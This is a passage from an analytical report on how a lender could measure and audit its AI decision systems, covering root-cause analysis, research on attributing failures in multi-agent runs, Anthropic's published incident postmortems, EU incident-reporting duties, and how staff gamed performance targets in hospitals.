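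Formal rules don't settle the cause either, because they can identify different steps. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for the step at which failure became inevitable, taking into account any agent whose job was to catch the mistake. Suppose an agent misreads a debt at step 2, and a checking agent approves the figure at step 4. The cause is step 2 under Zhang and colleagues' rule, but step 4 under Chen and colleagues' rule. Both answers are defensible, but engineers would repair the document reader under the first rule and the checking agent under the second.

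### The dispute over root causes

Some safety researchers reject the idea of a root cause. Richard Cook, an anaesthetist who studied accidents, made the best-known case in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998). Hospitals, power stations and similar systems have many layers of defence, so one fault rarely causes an accident. They always run with small faults, which staff work around. An accident happens when several faults combine, each necessary but not sufficient alone. Cook called attributing an accident to a single root cause "fundamentally wrong". He thought people did so more from a desire to blame something specific than from technical understanding. He also cautioned that hindsight makes warning signs look more obvious to investigators than they were to the people involved.

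In *The Problem with Root Cause Analysis*, Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017) examined how the method has worked in health care, which borrowed it from other industries. They object to the name because it encourages investigators to look for one cause and tell a simple, linear story. They also criticise the quality of many investigations, the weak remedies that follow, and the habit of studying each incident separately in each hospital. They would rather reform the method than abandon it.

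The lender's refusal fits Cook's account well. A monthly import can harm only applicants whose records have changed, and an unopened statement matters only if the data are wrong. Industry opinion is consistent with this account. Help Net Security's *AI compliance issues hit 2 in 5 large companies* reports on a survey of 1,000 senior leaders, who said that process-related problems contributed to 84% of their AI compliance incidents. The researchers describe workflows designed for people, in which AI leaves checks at the wrong point and handovers go unrecorded. But these are leaders' judgements, not the results of investigations, and "process-related" is broad enough to cover almost any incident.

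There are good arguments for root-cause analysis. Engineers can end some software failures by reversing a single change. If a programmer swaps two columns and the system starts reading debts as income, the swap explains the wrong refusals in a way that the staffing budget doesn't. A long list of factors can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible, since each of 12 managers can blame the other 11. Peerally and colleagues themselves discuss this "problem of many hands". Many practitioners also look for several root causes, despite the singular name.

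The two sides are easier to reconcile in a measure of root-cause identification. The lender could count a failure as explained once staff have shown that changing at least one contributing factor prevents it. It could list the other factors with the evidence for each. This would also fit the EDPS's call for systemic reviews that avoid scapegoating. Cook would still object if the lender presented the tested factor as the full explanation.

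### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

In early August 2025, users began to report worse answers from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic began investigating late that month and had identified the root causes by 12 September, according to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), also from Anthropic, describes three faults that overlapped in time.

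From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, until 29 August, when a routine change to how engineers spread traffic between servers raised the share. In the worst hour, it reached 16%. A misconfiguration on 25 August made some servers insert stray characters, such as Thai script in an answer to an English question. New code deployed at about the same time exposed a bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip, and the bug sometimes excluded the most likely next word from the system's options.

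The routing error did limited damage until the traffic change, which would have been harmless on its own. Cook describes this kind of combination. The number of failures is also arbitrary, because Anthropic could have logged one failure with several causes or three failures with one main cause each.

The compiler bug shows that a cause can meet a high standard of proof and still be incomplete. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the system occasionally dropped the most likely word, and added a workaround that stopped it. By August 2025 they had traced the problem to a mismatch in numerical precision and had code that reproduced it. They fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, believing they had solved the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely words, and this fault now reached users. If the lender had judged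 the December workaround by whether the problem recurred, it would have looked successful for eight months.

The deeper fault was hard to reproduce because it appeared and disappeared with unrelated conditions, including whether engineers had debugging tools on. They never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, a sensible precaution for users. In a root-cause rate, though, the bug would count only as a plausible cause of failures on Sonnet 4.

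The investigation took longer because Anthropic limits engineers' access to users' conversations to protect privacy. The lender faces a similar trade-off, because deleting applicants' files early protects their privacy but leaves more failures that nobody can reconstruct.

A similar episode followed within months, when users complained about the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes, which the company had resolved by 20 April 2026. One change was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful (Anthropic, quoted in Willison, 2026). InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that users' reports conflicted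 because each change affected different users at different times.

Whether this was a recurrence depends on how one describes the 2025 failure. The technical faults were new, so the earlier fixes had apparently held. But several faulty changes had again reached users at the same time, making the evidence hard to interpret. Both accounts rely on Anthropic's own investigations, although the company had little reason to invent such embarrassing details.

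### Finding the faulty step in an agent's run

Automated diagnosis would save organisations a lot of work if it were reliable. Zhang and colleagues built a test for it called Who&When, using 184 failed runs by 127 systems of cooperating agents. The agents had been trying to answer questions that required tasks such as web searches. Three experts read the logs and named the agent responsible and the decisive step for each failure. This took about 84 hours in total, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first labels. When language models tried the same task, the best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

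Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested models on both parts of Who&When, short runs averaging nine steps and long ones averaging 29. The best results were:

| | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible agent | 66.7% (Opus 5) | 82.1% (Opus 5) |
| Decisive step | 52.4% (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 39.3% (Opus 4.8) |

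The percentages for long runs are consistent with a test set of only 28 runs, where each run changes a score by 3.6 points, so the ranking of the models means little. Accuracy at identifying the responsible agent also overstates what an engineer learns, because an agent may act a dozen times in a run and the engineer must still find which action went wrong. Even the best models picked the wrong step in nearly half the short runs and about six in ten of the long ones.

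Zheng and colleagues also found signs that models contain more information about failures than their answers show. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Qwen 7B, a small open model. The classifier found the decisive step in 47.6% of short runs, while the model's own answers were right in 14.3% at best. The comparison favours the classifier because it was trained on labelled failures. A lender could use the technique only if it had its own labelled failures and access to the model's internals.

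More complete logs also make failures easier to trace. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failed runs with logs of everything each agent received and wrote. Using these logs, an automated investigator identified the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, accuracy fell to about 54% for agents and 17% for steps. Rerunning the system to test suspected steps raised step accuracy to 33.3%. Chen and colleagues also judged that in at least 21% of the Who&When failures, a developer could not reliably find the cause from the agents' outputs alone.

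In those results, the investigator knew the correct answer to the original task. Without it, step accuracy fell from 30.3% to 26.1%. The lender usually doesn't have the correct answer for applicants it refused. Chen and colleagues used older models than Zheng and colleagues did, so current models would probably score higher on the same runs.

The causes labelled "correct" in such tests are open to dispute. When Wang and colleagues re-examined 88 of the Who&When runs, they placed the origin of the fault earlier than the labelled step in 37 of them, often because the agents' plan already contained the wrong assumption. Of all 95 failures in their study, 34 had a second, independent fault that contributed to the outcome. This supports Cook's view, though a language model annotated the failures and no human checked whether its annotations agreed with those of other readers.

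A simple text search showed that a content filter at the company supplying the model crashed the coordinating agent in 26 of the 58 long Who&When runs. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The benchmark labels a different agent as the cause in 21 of those 25 runs, so a tool that correctly identified the crash could be marked wrong. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that researchers could extend the usual format, which attributes a failure to one agent and one step, to cover failures with several interacting causes.

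### Software failures with known causes

Diagnosis of ordinary software failures has improved even faster. OpenRCA, a public test, contains 335 failures with 68 gigabytes of logs and measurements. The best model originally solved about 11% of them, according to *Beyond Microservices* (2026). *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 90 cases from eight public collections, including OpenRCA. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, working through the coding tool Codex, ranked the faulty component first in 88.9% of them, at a cost of about 26 cents and in under five minutes per case. The two percentages come from different sets of cases, so they don't measure progress on one test.

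In one case, an online shop's basket program reported errors because it could no longer reach the program that tracks stock. The stock program reported no errors because it was receiving no requests. Some automated investigators followed a fixed procedure and wrongly identified the basket program as the cause. Those that could choose their own evidence found a log entry showing that the connection had failed, and traced the failure to the stock program. A lender could make the same mistake if its income-checking service stopped responding, because the first visible symptom might be a rise in refusals from a scoring model that was working correctly.

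The 88.9% figure applies to failures that have a findable cause. Bi and colleagues screened 542 cases and kept 348, from which they drew the 90 cases. They excluded cases where there were several faults, the records held no evidence of the fault, or the system was already misbehaving beforehand. These exclusions make the test fair, but they remove much of what makes real investigations difficult. Engineers had also created the faults deliberately, so they knew the answers. A correct answer only had to name the component that broke, not explain why it broke.

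An investigator can also name the right component for the wrong reasons. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites results from OpenRCA's successor in which agents identified a correct component 76.0% of the time but followed a verified path to it only 61.5% of the time. In the paper's own study of 5,000 automated diagnoses, reconstructing how a fault spread was harder than listing the components it reached, even when the diagnosis started from the right place. *DataTrace* (2026) cites a similar result in programming, where up to 23.2% of a model's successful repairs came from chaotic or unverified work.

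Investigators can also stop too soon. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) reports that the original OpenRCA agent often did not examine all available files and tended to settle on the first anomaly it found. A one-line cause field would hide both problems, so a second reader needs to see the evidence. IF4IT suggests tracking how completely an organisation preserves that evidence for each incident.

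### Legal duties to investigate and report

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. An incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident, and must then investigate.

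The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. It covers IT incidents generally, and requires firms to have procedures for identifying, documenting and addressing the root causes. Firms only have to report major incidents to the regulator.

| Rule | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Within 15 days of learning of the incident; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | A complete report if the first was incomplete, with no fixed date |
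| DORA | Within 4 hours of classing the incident as major, and 24 hours of learning of it | An update within 72 hours of the first report; a final report, with root causes, within a month of the latest update |

Article 73 is in the same chapter of the AI Act as Article 86, which gives the right to an explanation, so lawyers can make the same arguments about whether Article 73 already applies.

The two laws use "cause" in different senses. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the deadline depends on whether the AI system caused the harm, which a provider may be able to judge within days. DORA's final report concerns why the technology failed, which can take much longer to establish. The AI Act also requires providers to inform the authorities before altering a system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Restoring an older version is often the quickest way to stop the harm,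 but it can destroy evidence, so a provider should save a full copy of the faulty system first.

Many of the lender's failures would fall outside both laws, even if it operated in the EU. One outdated debt record, for example, would probably not be reportable under either. A crash in the scoring service could be reportable under DORA if it was serious enough. A model that ran smoothly while refusing too many applicants of one ethnic group might not count as a technology incident, but could be reportable under Article 73 as a breach of anti-discrimination law.

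There is no established figure for the share of public AI incidents with a proven technical cause. The AI Incident Database relies heavily on press reports, and its classification scheme separates known technical causes from potential ones because reporters seldom have access to the system. Even if such a figure existed, it would cover newsworthy failures, which are unlikely to resemble a lender's routine ones.

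### Recalculating the lender's rate

The lender can't find the cause of a failure that nobody recorded, but it can estimate how many it missed. Ecologists count the fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The lender has two ways of catching failures, its own monitoring and its customers' complaints. If they work independently:

**Estimated failures = (found by monitoring × found by complaints) ÷ found by both**

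Suppose monitoring finds 30 failures over two months and customer complaints reveal 20, with 12 in both groups. The lender has then recorded 38 different failures (30 + 20 − 12). Monitoring found 12 of the 20 failures that customers complained about, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all failures, there were about 50 in total (30 ÷ 0.6), including about 12 that neither monitoring nor complaints caught.

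Staff record a cause for 34 of the 38 failures. The lender then gives the same files to a second team, which tries to reproduce each failure without seeing the first team's conclusions. The second team confirms 17 of the 34 causes.

| | Share of 38 recorded failures | Share of 50 estimated failures |
|---|---|---|
| Cause recorded (34) | 89% | 68% |
| Cause confirmed by the second team (17) | 45% | 34% |

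The lender could truthfully publish any of these four percentages as its root-cause identification rate. The formal definition uses recorded failures, so the official figure is 89% or 45%, depending on the standard of proof. The 17 unconfirmed causes are plausible but untested. Some of the failures may be too rare to reproduce, or the lender may have deleted the data.

The estimate of 50 is uncertain. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from the 38 already recorded to about 61. The assumption that the channels are independent matters even more. Suppose complaints staff told the monitoring team about six of the 12 shared failures. Monitoring then found only 24 on its own, six of which also came from complaints, and the estimate rises to 80 (24 × 20 ÷ 6). The number of recorded failures is still 38, but the share of the estimated total with a recorded cause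 falls from 68% to 43%. The estimate can also be too high. If engineers fix most of the faults that monitoring finds before any customer notices, few failures will appear in both channels, which inflates the estimate.

Neither version includes failures that both channels are bound to miss, such as wrongful refusals that no applicant questions. If there were 25 such failures, the formula would still give 50. The random samples and test loans described earlier are better ways to look for them.

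The number of wrong decisions each failure causes also matters. If the 38 recorded failures caused 200 wrong decisions, and the four that staff couldn't explain caused 120 of them, the lender would have recorded a cause for 89% of its failures but for only 40% of the resulting wrong decisions.

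## Do the measures stay informative once they are targets?

The lender could truthfully publish four different root-cause rates for the same investigations, from 34% to 89%. A manager who only wanted to know how well investigations were going might look at the lowest. If the board tied bonuses to the rate, the same manager would have a reason to publish the highest, and to define failures and causes in ways that raised it further.

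### Goodhart and Campbell

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, described a version of this problem in 1975, when governments were trying to steer the economy by controlling the money supply. He wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers rely on it as a means of control. The pattern may be real, but Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart’s Law?* that it depends on the institutions in place when the data were collected. At the lender, longer reviews may well catch more errors now. If the lender starts to reward them, staff can leave files open over lunch, and review time will be a weaker indicator of how many errors they catch.

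The American psychologist Donald Campbell drew a similar conclusion about social programmes in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He thought that using an indicator to make decisions makes it less accurate, and that the pressure to improve it distorts the work it is meant to monitor. Some American police forces, for example, were under pressure to raise the share of crimes they solved. Officers could do this by not recording a complaint until they had solved the case. They could also help burglars get lighter sentences in return for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which, one researcher believed, the burglars had not committed. Delayed recording made the statistics less accurate. Any false confessions did too, and they also let the real burglars escape.

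Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) point out in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that people now use Goodhart's name for several distinct problems. Three of them matter most for the lender: staff may neglect whatever nobody measures, change the definitions that decide which cases count, or record things that did not happen.

| | Neglect | Changed definitions | False records |
|---|---|---|---|
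| Coverage | Reviewers rush each case | Managers reclassify decisions as low-impact | Staff click "accept" on files they never opened |
| Latency | Staff send template letters and abandon overdue requests | An acknowledgement stops the clock | Staff backdate replies |
| Root-cause rate | Investigators stop at the first plausible cause | "Human error" or "data quality" counts as a cause | Staff mark untested causes as confirmed |

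Suppose the board sets a coverage target of 90%. The lender can meet it by reviewing 1,200 more decisions, or by reclassifying 1,334 unreviewed ones as minor. If the target is 100%, reviewing the remaining 2,000 decisions at eight minutes each would take 267 hours, while clicking "accept" on them at five seconds each would take less than three. In an opinion piece for Business Today, a partner at KPMG India warns that a team that used to review 50 decisions a day may soon face 500, and that review can then turn into approval without anyone choosing it.

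A target for explanation time gives lenders a reason to send everyone the same letter citing "our lending criteria", because it can go out within the hour. A deadline also gives staff little reason to answer requests that have already missed it. If the target is to answer 90% of requests within 30 days, a reply on day 31 doesn't count towards it, so staff get a better figure by leaving the late request unanswered and working on a new one.

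"Human error" is a convenient root cause for investigators to record because it is so often true. At a detection rate of 60%, 132 of the system's wrong decisions take effect each month, and a reviewer has passed 72 of them. An investigator could truthfully record "human error" for all 72. At 100% coverage, the same entry would fit every wrong decision that took effect, so meeting the coverage target would also make a lender's root-cause target easier to meet. "Data quality" is nearly as flexible, since most wrong decisions involve some figure that could have been more accurate or more recent.

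### What the hospital targets achieved

The best-studied comparable target is the English rule that emergency departments must admit, discharge or transfer nearly all patients within four hours of arrival. The government introduced it in the early 2000s and set it at 98% of patients, then later lowered it to 95%. Managers could lose their jobs over poor results, and in 2011–12 a hospital that missed the weekly target paid a fine of about $300 for each patient who stayed longer than four hours, roughly twice the average payment for treating a patient.

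Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, cite official figures showing that the share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004, although more people were using the departments.

The target probably also saved lives. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) had no hospitals without the target to compare with, so they studied the large spike in departures just before the four-hour mark. They estimated the distribution of waits without the spike, then compared patients' outcomes under the actual and estimated distributions. For patients affected by the target, the average wait fell by 21 minutes, or 8%, and deaths within 30 days fell by 14%. Doctors also admitted more patients to wards, apparently often as placeholders to stop the four-hour clock, which raised government payments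 for inpatient care by about 5%. The fall in deaths varied with how ill patients were but not with how full the wards were, which suggests that the shorter waits saved lives, rather than the extra admissions.

The estimate assumes that patients whom staff hurried through before the four-hour mark were similar to those they did not hurry, but the researchers could test this only on recorded characteristics. *National targets, process transformation and local consequences in an NHS emergency department* cites a less favourable systematic review, in which the target did not consistently improve clinical outcomes.

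Plenty of evidence shows gaming through all three mechanisms. At one large hospital, staff met a target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Bevan and Hood report that 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but they defined these emergencies differently, and the share of calls they put in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Inspectors found signs that a third of the services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency department patients left within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had.

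New Zealand set a similar target in 2009, for 95% of patients to leave the emergency department within six hours. *New Zealand’s emergency department target* (Tenbensel, Chalmers and colleagues, 2017) compared the reported length of stay at four hospitals with a total that included time in short-stay units, where staff could move patients for observation. Both fell until 2010, after which only the reported figure kept falling.

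Two years later, Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, looked for false times in the same hospitals' records, which no one outside the hospitals had verified. About 10% of stays recorded as 360 to 369 minutes should be exactly 360 minutes. At one hospital the share reached 24%, which suggests that staff were recording exactly six hours for patients who had stayed slightly longer. Gaming increased after the hospitals had made their real improvements, and the researchers attributed the worst of it more to senior managers' strategies than to frontline staff's motives.

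A study of English hospitals from 2002 to 2007 found no harmful side effects. *Implementing performance improvement in New Zealand emergency departments* objects that the study examined only deaths and admissions, and that gaming may not show up in national totals if each hospital does it differently. Both sets of findings can be right, because a target can shorten waits and save lives while the figure used to measure waits becomes steadily less accurate.

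### From hospitals to AI decisions

Explanation latency is the measure most like a hospital wait, since it is also timed against a deadline and the person waiting can say when they got an answer. The lender should expect a similar pattern, with real gains at first and more manipulation of records once the easy improvements have been made. It shouldn't assume that mild pressure will prevent this. New Zealand had no formal penalties, and pressure on hospitals came mainly through informal contact such as phone calls to their chief executives.

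Coverage is a worse target than waiting time. A shorter wait is usually good for a patient in itself. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* summarises an observational study of more than five million patients in England, in which admission delays of six to eight hours were associated with one extra death for every 82 patients delayed. A review that catches nothing doesn't help the applicant, so pressure to do more reviews could lead to gaming without the benefit. Unlike a patient, who knows how long they waited, an applicant also can't tell whether anyone opened their file.

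Automatic timestamps are harder to alter than times that a nurse types in, but software also makes some ways of gaming the measures easier. A language model can produce 400 plausible letters or 20 plausible causes in minutes, so empty paperwork now takes staff much less effort.

Direct evidence from AI governance mostly concerns classification. When a US federal agency classes a use of AI as high-impact, it must apply safeguards required by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and do more paperwork. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies need only certify that they have certain uses of off-the-shelf software, but must report each high-impact use individually. According to Government Executive (2026), agencies reported 445 high-impact uses, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*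 (2026) lists another 110 systems as "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact". If agencies had classed these as high-impact too, the total would have been about a quarter higher.

The figures show how much judgements about classification can change a denominator, but they do not prove that agencies gamed the label. Agencies may have had good reasons to exempt the 110 systems, and a department that runs hospitals would naturally have more high-impact uses than most. FedScoop reports that agencies vary substantially in what they disclose as high-impact, which could reflect different work, different readings of the rules or both.

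Cigna's 1.2-second reviews and the British recruiters who barely looked at low-scoring candidates are also examples of approval by click. But nobody studied these organisations before and after a target was introduced, so the hospital research is better evidence of what targets change.

### How the measures compete

The lender's reviewers have 800 hours a month, enough to spend eight minutes on each of 6,000 decisions or six minutes on each of 8,000. If they catch 60% of errors at eight minutes, they correct 108 of the 180 errors in the decisions they review. If they reviewed all 8,000 decisions, which contain 240 errors, they would have to catch more than 45% of the errors to correct more than 108. At the 40% assumed earlier for six-minute reviews, they would correct 96. Raising coverage from 75% to 100% would therefore let 12 more wrong decisions take effect.

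Explanations and investigations take time from the same experts. Suppose the lender's specialists have 300 hours a month. They spend 200 on explanations, at half an hour for each of 400 requests, and 100 on investigations, at five hours for each of 20 failures. Requests arrive unevenly, so meeting a shorter deadline requires keeping more hours free for busy weeks. If the specialists reserve 240 hours for explanations, they have 60 left for failures. They can investigate 12 failures for five hours each, which lowers the root-cause rate, or all 20 for three hours each, which lowers the standard of proof and may leave the rate unchanged.

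Better monitoring lowers the root-cause rate at first because it finds failures faster than staff can explain them. If a new tool raises the number of failures the lender finds each month from 20 to 30, and investigators still explain 16, the rate drops from 80% to 53%. A manager with a target of 80% would be better off without the tool. The lender should therefore publish the number of recorded failures and set no target for reducing it.

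Some investments help more than one measure. Saving the inputs and model version with every decision reduces the time needed for both explanations and investigations, so they compete less for specialists. Hiring more reviewers lets a company review more decisions without spending less time on each. A board that sets all three targets without funding such investments is in effect asking staff to choose which one to game.

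### A one-page report

A board that sees only that the lender has met a target can't tell what happened. Bevan and Hood list four possibilities: all is well, unmeasured work has suffered, staff have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or someone has manipulated the data to hide a failure. Pairing each measure with checks that get worse when staff take the obvious shortcut helps the board distinguish these. The baselines below come from the lender's earlier tests, including the two-month count of 38 failures.

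| Measure | Checks | First target | Who verifies | Restrict or stop if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage: 75% | Detection rate 60%; 20% of reviews too short to have opened the file | Coverage stays at 75%; detection 70%; short reviews 5% | Internal audit | Detection is below 50% over a quarter |
| Latency: median 9 days, all requests | 90% of explanations pass the fidelity test; 24% of requests open after 30 days | Median 6 days; none open past a legal deadline; fidelity at least 90% | Compliance staff who don't write explanations | 11 or more of 50 explanations fail |
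| Root-cause rate: 89% | 45% independently confirmed; 25% of fixed failures recur within six months | 60% confirmed; recurrence no higher | Engineers from another team | An unexplained failure is still affecting applicants |

The lender should collect about three months of data before it sets any target, while nobody gains from a good figure, and then keep the target for at least a year. Soviet planners based each year's target on the previous year's output, so a sensible factory manager beat the plan by 5% rather than 25%. Reviewers have the same reason to hold back if they expect every improvement to raise next year's target.

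#### Coverage and detection

The lender's first target is to keep coverage unchanged, because it doesn't yet know whether more reviews would correct more errors. If it seeds 100 errors a month, it can use the 300 from each quarter to estimate the detection rate to within about six percentage points. A rise from 60% to 70% would therefore probably be real, and a fall below 50% would almost never happen by chance.

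Auditors should write the seeded cases, both wrong and correct, and hold the answer key. False overrides already need monitoring. If reviewers detect 60% of wrong decisions, they introduce more errors than they correct once they wrongly change more than about 1.9% of correct decisions.

Auditors also need to check the denominator. Even if a random sample of 300 of the lender's 92,000 minor decisions contained no misclassified cases, the 92,000 could still include up to about 920 high-impact decisions, more than a tenth of the official 8,000. It makes more sense to concentrate on recently reclassified types of decision and have an auditor classify them without knowing the current label.

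If detection falls below 50%, the lender should stop counting review as a safeguard. It would then use the system only for decisions it was willing to automate completely, with the legal protections that apply to automated decisions, and loan officers would make the rest without seeing the system's output.

#### Latency and fidelity

Where applicants are legally entitled to an answer within a month, the target is to answer all of them in that time, even though the lender now manages only 76%. The lender can choose its own target for the median time, and six days is realistic because saving the records for each decision should remove about three days of reconstruction.

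To verify the times, compliance staff can compare case files with phone and email logs, and ask a sample of applicants when they received their reasons. The English patient survey suggests that asking applicants can be useful. Staff can also look for a spike in recorded times just before the deadline. A spike alone proves little, since people hurry to meet deadlines, but staff can read the letters in it first.

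If the true pass rate is 90%, a monthly sample of 50 would contain 11 or more failures by chance about once in 100 months. When a sample has that many failures, the lender should stop sending generated explanations and have staff write them from the records. If staff can't establish why the system refused someone either, the lender should stop using the system to refuse that type of application.

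#### Causes and recurrence

The lender should set the target on confirmed causes and report recorded causes only for comparison. With about 19 failures a month, a single file moves the monthly rate by five percentage points, so the target should cover six months. Someone outside both teams of investigators should decide whether a new failure repeats an old one.

An unexplained failure that has ended may only need watching. If the failure is still producing wrong decisions, the lender should suspend the affected type of decision until staff find the cause or contain the damage, for example by restoring an older version of the system. A guess entered in the cause field should not be enough to resume those decisions.

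Rules like these have a precedent in the United States, where federal agencies must stop or pause any high-impact AI that doesn't meet the government's minimum requirements, as the National Law Review explains. The rules also need someone willing to apply them. Dan Leiva, an AI adviser quoted in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, says that people need the authority to stop a system, and that nobody will use that authority if they are penalized for it. By that standard, the lender can't give the decision to a manager whose bonus depends on the number of loans.

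### The cost, and whether more measures mean more gaming

A rough monthly budget for the checks might look like this:

| Check | Hours |
|---|---|
| Reviewing 200 seeded cases, half of them correct | 40 |
| Testing 50 explanations for fidelity | 25 |
| Trying to reproduce 19 failures | 76 |
| Reclassifying 100 minor decisions | 10 |
| Comparing times with phone and email logs | 5 |
| Total | 156 |

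That is about a fifth of the time the lender spends on reviews, not counting the time needed to write the seeded cases. In the same hours, the lender could do 1,170 more reviews at eight minutes each and raise coverage to about 90%, which a board may find more appealing. But the lender would have no way of knowing whether those reviews corrected anything. A lender with 200 decisions a month is too small to run this programme and wouldn't get reliable monthly figures from it. It could pool a year's results and have outsiders try to reproduce only its most serious failures.

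A more fundamental objection is that people can game each new measure too. Hospitals' star ratings used about 50 kinds of target, and gaming was still common. Bevan and Hood also cite an economic model by Holmström and Milgrom in which serious distortion occurs when important parts of the work go unmeasured, whether the indicators are few and good or many and poor. Campbell expected several imperfect indicators to work better than one, but acknowledged that others doubted it.

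The objection is strongest if the lender pays bonuses on all the figures. Reviewers would then have a reason to learn to recognize seeded cases, and letter writers would have a reason to find out which explanations compliance staff will test. The KPMG partner recommends using data on reviewers to show where they need training or support, not to punish them. Bevan and Hood suggest making the timing and details of monitoring unpredictable, auditing the data behind the figures, and visiting in person. An auditor who sits with reviewers for a morning may notice that the payslip takes two minutes to load, which would explain why nobody opens it.

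Stop rules bring some of the pressure back, because suspending a system costs money and managers will want to avoid it, so people who don't run the system have to carry out the checks. They should also test the checks periodically by re-examining a random sample of decisions that reviewers have passed. If the detection rate on seeded errors has risen from 60% to 90% but the sample contains as many missed errors as before, reviewers have probably learned to recognise the seeded cases, and the auditors need to write new ones.
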